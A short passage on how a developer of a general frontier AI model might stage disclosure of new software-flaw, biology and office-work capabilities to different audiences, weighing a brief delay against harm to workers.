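Frontier models are general, so a developer could find all three abilities in the same model in the same week. It would then have to decide who learns each result first, sending the software flaws to software makers, the biology results to health officials and the office results to everyone. But if it publishes results that show a huge advance in office work, rivals and criminals will guess that the model is also better at hacking. The developer might reasonably hold those results back for a few weeks while software makers start fixing the flaws, since criminals can break into a company's systems faster than employers can replace a department. A year's delay would be much harder to justify to bookkeepers whose jobs are at risk.
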